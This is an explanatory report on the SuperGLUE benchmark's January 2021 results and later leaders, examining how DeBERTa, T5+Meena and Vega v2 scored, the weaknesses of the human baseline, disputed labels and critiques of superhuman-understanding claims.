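| SuperGLUE score | 89.3 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

The ensemble's scores differ from the single model's only on CB, COPA and WiC, so the team most likely combined models for those three tasks and reused the single model's answers for the other five. The ensemble got eight more answers right on COPA, about 15 more on WiC and one more on CB. These roughly 24 answers moved DeBERTa from below T5+Meena to first place. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), published in March, still listed it first, at 90.3.

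### What was T5+Meena?

Meena was a chatbot that Google presented in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It learned to predict the next token of a reply from up to seven earlier turns. Crowdworkers judged whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on these two measures, and people averaged 86%.

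VentureBeat noted in January 2021 that Google had not yet given details of how T5+Meena worked. A September 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues at Google probably describes the method. They used a variant of the Meena chatbot, trained on more data, to write additional training examples, then fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on both these and the original labelled examples.

The method, Unsupervised Data Generation (UDG), reverses GPT-3's few-shot approach. Instead of answering a question, the model receives sample texts and a description of the answer wanted, and writes a new question to fit:

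- Few-shot answering chooses the label y with the highest P(y | task description, solved examples, question x).
- UDG draws a new question x from P(x | task description, sample texts, description of label y).

Wang and colleagues argued that this is closer to the text a language model trains on, because the label often comes first on web pages. A film review, for instance, usually follows its star rating. For COPA, the model received the premise "My computer screen went blank" and the word "because", and wrote "The power went out." For WSC, it received the name Ann and the pronoun "she", and wrote two sentences in which Ann has had bad luck and "never wins at cards". The model could generate as many examples as the team wanted, though some did not fit their labels.

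The paper never uses the name "T5+Meena", so the link is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. The paper's system, T5+UDG, has exactly the same scores as T5+Meena on CB, MultiRC, ReCoRD and WiC, including both metrics where a task has two. On the other four tasks it scores 0.1 to 0.7 points higher, which brings its SuperGLUE score to 90.4. The difference on WSC is a single question. The 90.4 probably comes from a later submission of the same system with new answers for those four tasks. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2021) also says that T5 passed the human score because of UDG, probably based on the Google paper.

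T5+Meena's gains also fit this explanation. About four-fifths of its improvement over T5 came from COPA, WSC and CB, the three tasks with the fewest training examples. Additional examples could help most on these tasks, particularly WSC, where T5 could learn only from the examples with a positive answer.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, using only the generated examples and no human labels. It scored 78.1, which was 6.3 points above GPT-3's few-shot score and about 4 points below what T5-Large had achieved with the labelled training sets.

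If T5+Meena was an early version of T5+UDG, its improvement is easier to explain than DeBERTa's. Google started from the published T5 model and added generated examples, so most of the rise from 89.3 to 90.2 probably came from those examples.

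## Did these systems outperform people, and what did later entries add?

DeBERTa and T5+Meena both scored slightly above the human baseline on average, but only because of one task, MultiRC. The DeBERTa ensemble led by 0.5 points, but people did better on five of the eight tasks. The human baseline is also too imprecise to show whether a half-point lead is real. By October 2022 the best system, Vega v2, led by 1.5 points and would have stayed ahead without MultiRC, though it still scored below people on WiC.

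### People and machines, task by task

The differences and averages below are calculations from the published, rounded scores.

| Task | People | DeBERTa ensemble | Difference | T5+Meena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 | 91.3 | +2.3 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.65 | −0.7 | 96.7 | −0.65 |
| COPA | 100 | 98.4 | −1.6 | 97.4 | −2.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 | 75.65 | +8.8 |
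| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 | 93.85 | +2.35 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 | 92.7 | −0.9 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 | 77.9 | −2.1 |
| WSC | 100 | 95.9 | −4.1 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| SuperGLUE score | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 | 90.2 | +0.4 |

The DeBERTa ensemble's 9.1-point lead over people on MultiRC adds 1.1 points to its SuperGLUE score, more than twice its overall lead. Most of the MultiRC gap comes from exact match, where the ensemble scores 63.7 and people score 51.9. On the other seven tasks, the ensemble averages 92.3 and people average 93.1. T5+Meena is just behind the ensemble on the leaderboard.

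The single DeBERTa model led people by only about 0.09 points before rounding, the value of one WSC question.

### Where the 89.8 came from

Wang and colleagues took the human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier papers. For the other four tasks, they hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker practised on up to 30 examples and could check every answer against the official one. To qualify for the test, a worker had to complete at least five practice examples and score at or above the median. Five qualified workers then answered each test question, and their majority answer was scored.

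The samples and the pay varied widely between tasks, as Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) showed in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of comparisons between systems and people.

| Task | Questions people answered | Questions in the test set | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | $23.75 |
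| WSC | 146 | 146 | $23.75 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | not given |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | $17.00 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | $3.60 |
| MultiRC | accounts differ | 166 | not given |

Declerck and colleagues write that four native speakers answered all 166 MultiRC questions, but Wang and colleagues write that the human score comes from an early release containing only part of the test set. Wang and colleagues are probably right, since they assembled the benchmark. If so, people and machines answered different sets of questions on MultiRC, the task that decided the result.

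A score of 89% on 100 BoolQ questions has a standard error of about 3.1 points, or 0.4 points of the SuperGLUE score. The uncertainty from BoolQ alone is therefore nearly as large as the ensemble's lead.

Small samples also make some of the human leads uncertain. People scored 100% on COPA, but they answered only 100 of the 500 questions. The DeBERTa ensemble got eight of the 500 wrong, so it would also score 100% on about one in six random samples of 100 questions. The human lead on WSC is more certain because people answered the whole test set.

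For most tasks, the human results behind the overall score of 89.8 come from a small panel of briefly trained non-experts who vote, which usually beats a typical individual. The human score on WiC is instead the average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. A majority vote might have raised that score and widened the human lead on the task.

### Low pay, wrong labels and the metrics

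Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have made people less careful. Machines led by most on ReCoRD, which paid $3.60 an hour, and MultiRC, for which the pay is unknown. ReCoRD's low pay fits this idea, but machines also led on BoolQ, which paid $23.75 an hour. The researchers did not repeat the tasks at higher pay, so the effect remains a guess.

The evidence for wrong labels is more direct. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" is labeled false. In another, about how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died, "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled true but "81" is labeled false, even though the text gives his age as 81. Under exact match, a person who answers either question sensibly gets no credit for it.

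Such errors don't automatically favour machines, because people and machines are scored against the same labels and a random mistake lowers both scores equally. Machines gain an advantage only if the mistakes follow a pattern that also appears in the training examples, and these two show no obvious pattern. They may explain the low exact-match scores of both people and machines better than they explain the machines' lead.

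Declerck and colleagues report that CB has patterns. When a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", the official label is that the speaker rejects the claim "they should abolish it". Declerck and colleagues object that not thinking a claim is true differs from thinking it is false. The objection is weak for this sentence, which in ordinary English means that the speaker opposes abolition. People outscored both January 2021 systems on CB, so the pattern gave machines no visible advantage over people.

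Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier result on GLUE that offers some support for their view. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed, the human advantage grew by more than 3 points on average. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the filter selects questions that people find clear. But on some tasks the systems did worse on these clear questions than on the full test set, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the unclear ones.

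In 2019, Raffel and colleagues suspected that the metrics for MultiRC and ReCoRD, two tasks on which T5 already outscored people, favoured machine-made answers.

### The WiC test in Copenhagen

Twenty-five participants at a 2022 language technology conference in Copenhagen judged whether the word in each of six WiC items had the same sense in both contexts.

| Word | Contexts | Official answer | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
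|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | "the line was dead" / "a dedicated line" | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | a mother's love / the theater as a first love | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | dough that does not work easily / "work the phones" | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "fall asleep" / "she fell to pieces" | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life / a clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |
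| take | take sugar in coffee / take a reading | different | 4 | 21 |

On three of the six items (line, fall and picture), most participants disagreed with the official answer. These three also appear in the critique's list of problematic examples, so the six were probably not a random sample. The test shows that educated readers disagree on some WiC items, but it can't show how many such items there are.

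Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support claims of superhuman language understanding. They say it doesn't support the opposite claim either, because nobody had compared people and systems under fair conditions. This is a reasonable reading of the January 2021 results. The two systems and the human panels performed about equally well on average, and it's unclear from the data which was better.

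### What people made of the result

In its announcement, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". It conceded in the same paragraph that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. For the human baseline, crowdworkers practised on at most 30 examples, while systems could train on between 250 and 101,000 labelled examples per task.

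Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat that the result came from innovations such as learning from unlabelled text, but he saw no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond "a small remaining margin". No successor was planned in the near term. Consistent with his prediction, the top score rose by only one more point over the next 21 months.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected to treating any such test as a measure of general ability. They argued that SuperGLUE's tasks were a convenience sample, because its creators chose them partly for practical reasons and did not start from a theory of what language understanding requires. The tasks also mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. Raji and colleagues cited Microsoft's "milestone" sentence as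 an example of a company using a benchmark in its marketing.

They accepted that a collection like this can show whether a model performs well across the tasks it includes. But SuperGLUE's rules allowed a separately trained model for each task, so a high score showed that one method worked on eight tasks, but not necessarily that a single trained model could do all eight.

### The leaders from July 2021 to October 2022

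Four more systems had taken first place by October 2022. The last two columns help show whether the systems' lead over people still depended on MultiRC and whether any system matched people on WiC.

| System | Developer | Date | Parameters | SuperGLUE score | Average without MultiRC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | – | 2019 | – | 89.8 | 93.1 | 80.0 |
| DeBERTa ensemble | Microsoft | 6 January 2021 | 1.5 billion per model | 90.3 | 92.3 | 77.5 |
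| ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 3 July 2021 | 10 billion | 90.6 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| Turing NLR v5 | Microsoft | between July 2021 and February 2022 | 5.4 billion | 90.9 | 93.1 | 77.1 |
| ST-MoE-32B | Google | February 2022 | 269 billion | 91.2 | 93.1 | 77.7 |
| Vega v2 | JD.com and partners | 8 October 2022 | 6 billion | 91.3 | 93.6 | 77.4 |

With MultiRC excluded, Turing NLR v5 and ST-MoE-32B matched the overall human score, and Vega v2 exceeded it by half a point. Vega v2 beat the human score on five tasks and trailed on COPA, WiC and WSC. The evidence that machines had passed the human baseline was therefore stronger in late 2022 than in January 2021, although the baseline had the same faults.

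Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained ERNIE 3.0 on both masked language modelling and next-word prediction. They also trained it on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. The model received a fact with a sentence expressing it and had to fill in a hidden part of one or the other. But the paper describes the knowledge graph as part of the Chinese training data. The English data it lists for SuperGLUE are ordinary text collections like RoBERTa's, so there is no evidence that the graph helped on this benchmark.

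ERNIE 3.0 scored 0.3 points higher than the DeBERTa ensemble on SuperGLUE. It answered four more CB questions and two more WSC questions correctly, and without those six answers it would have scored lower than the ensemble.

The leaderboard that Sun and colleagues reproduce adds to the evidence that T5+Meena and T5+UDG were the same system. By July 2021 Google's entry, still named T5+Meena, had risen to 90.4, with the same task scores that Google later published for T5+UDG.

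**Turing NLR v5** was trained to find words that a second model had replaced in a text and to restore the originals, as Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* explains. A version with 434 million parameters did about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa on MNLI, a sentence-pair task from GLUE.

*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) introduced ST-MoE-32B, a "mixture of experts" model. Some of its layers contain 64 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. So although it has 269 billion parameters, it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion.

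Zoph and colleagues also compared a smaller mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. The mixture of experts averaged 87.4 on SuperGLUE's development sets, compared with 85.1 for the ordinary model, and did worse only on CB and WSC, the two smallest tasks. The team took this as a sign that it had overfitted the few training examples in those tasks. The evidence is thin, because the differences amount to one question on CB and two on WSC.

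Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) added a second stage to Vega v2's pretraining in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*. After ordinary masked language modelling, the model predicted the tokens of its training text again, and the team recorded which ones it got wrong. In a sentence calling Thomas Edison "an American inventor", for example, it gave "excellent" a probability of 0.44 and "American" only 0.40. The second stage then hid the tokens the model had missed.

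For CB, COPA and WSC, the Vega v2 team kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a prompt, a set of extra input vectors, with guidance from a prompt for a related task. They also used DeBERTa's disentangled attention and SiFT, but left out its enhanced mask decoder, which had been useless in their preliminary tests.

Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters, scored higher than Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion and reached 90.4. Zhong and colleagues concluded that making models ever larger may not be cost-effective. The two models differed in much besides size, but Vega v2's result shows that a model of its size could rank first.

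For Vega v2, Zhong and colleagues used "transductive fine-tuning" on the tasks with more training data to reduce the gap between training and test sets. In this technique, the model labels some text itself and then trains on those labels as well. The text usually comes from the test set, but SuperGLUE banned any use of unlabelled test questions in development. Zhong and colleagues don't specify which text they used, so it is unclear whether they followed the rule.

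### Why did Vega v2 score −0.4 on the diagnostic?

SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set of sentence pairs, which doesn't count towards the SuperGLUE score. Guessing still scores 0 on this set, but a perfect result is now 100 instead of 1. BERT scored 23.0. In the leaderboard scores reproduced by Declerck and colleagues, people scored 76.6, PaLM 72.9, ST-MoE-32B 72.3 and Vega v2 −0.4.

The most likely explanation is that the Vega team did not submit real answers for the diagnostic. Teams were supposed to use their RTE model for it, and Vega v2 scored 96.0 on RTE, the best result of any leader. A model that good at judging whether one sentence follows from another would be unlikely to score at chance level on a similar test.

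Vega v2 also scored 100 for gender parity on a second diagnostic, which checks whether changing a pronoun's gender changes the answer. A system can get 100 by giving the same answer every time. One of the original SuperGLUE baselines, which averaged word vectors, had the same pair of scores, −0.4 and 100. The Vega team may have uploaded that baseline's answers or some other placeholder, but this is an inference, since their paper doesn't mention the diagnostics.

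### WiC and later uses of the tasks

WiC scores hardly changed after T5, which had already reached 76.9. T5+Meena scored 77.9 in January 2021, higher than any of the four later leaders. Disputed labels, like those in the Copenhagen test, may have limited what any system could score, but they would have limited people too, and people scored 80.0.

Researchers also used SuperGLUE tasks to test chatbots without fine-tuning. Declerck and colleagues cite early ChatGPT scores of 86.8 on BoolQ, 85.2 on RTE, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA, where guessing would score about 50. GPT-3 had scored 92.0 on COPA when its input included solved examples, so ChatGPT's low score may partly reflect how the testers posed the questions.

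Stanford's annual AI Index covered SuperGLUE in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists MMLU, a test with questions from many academic subjects, as the benchmark for language understanding.
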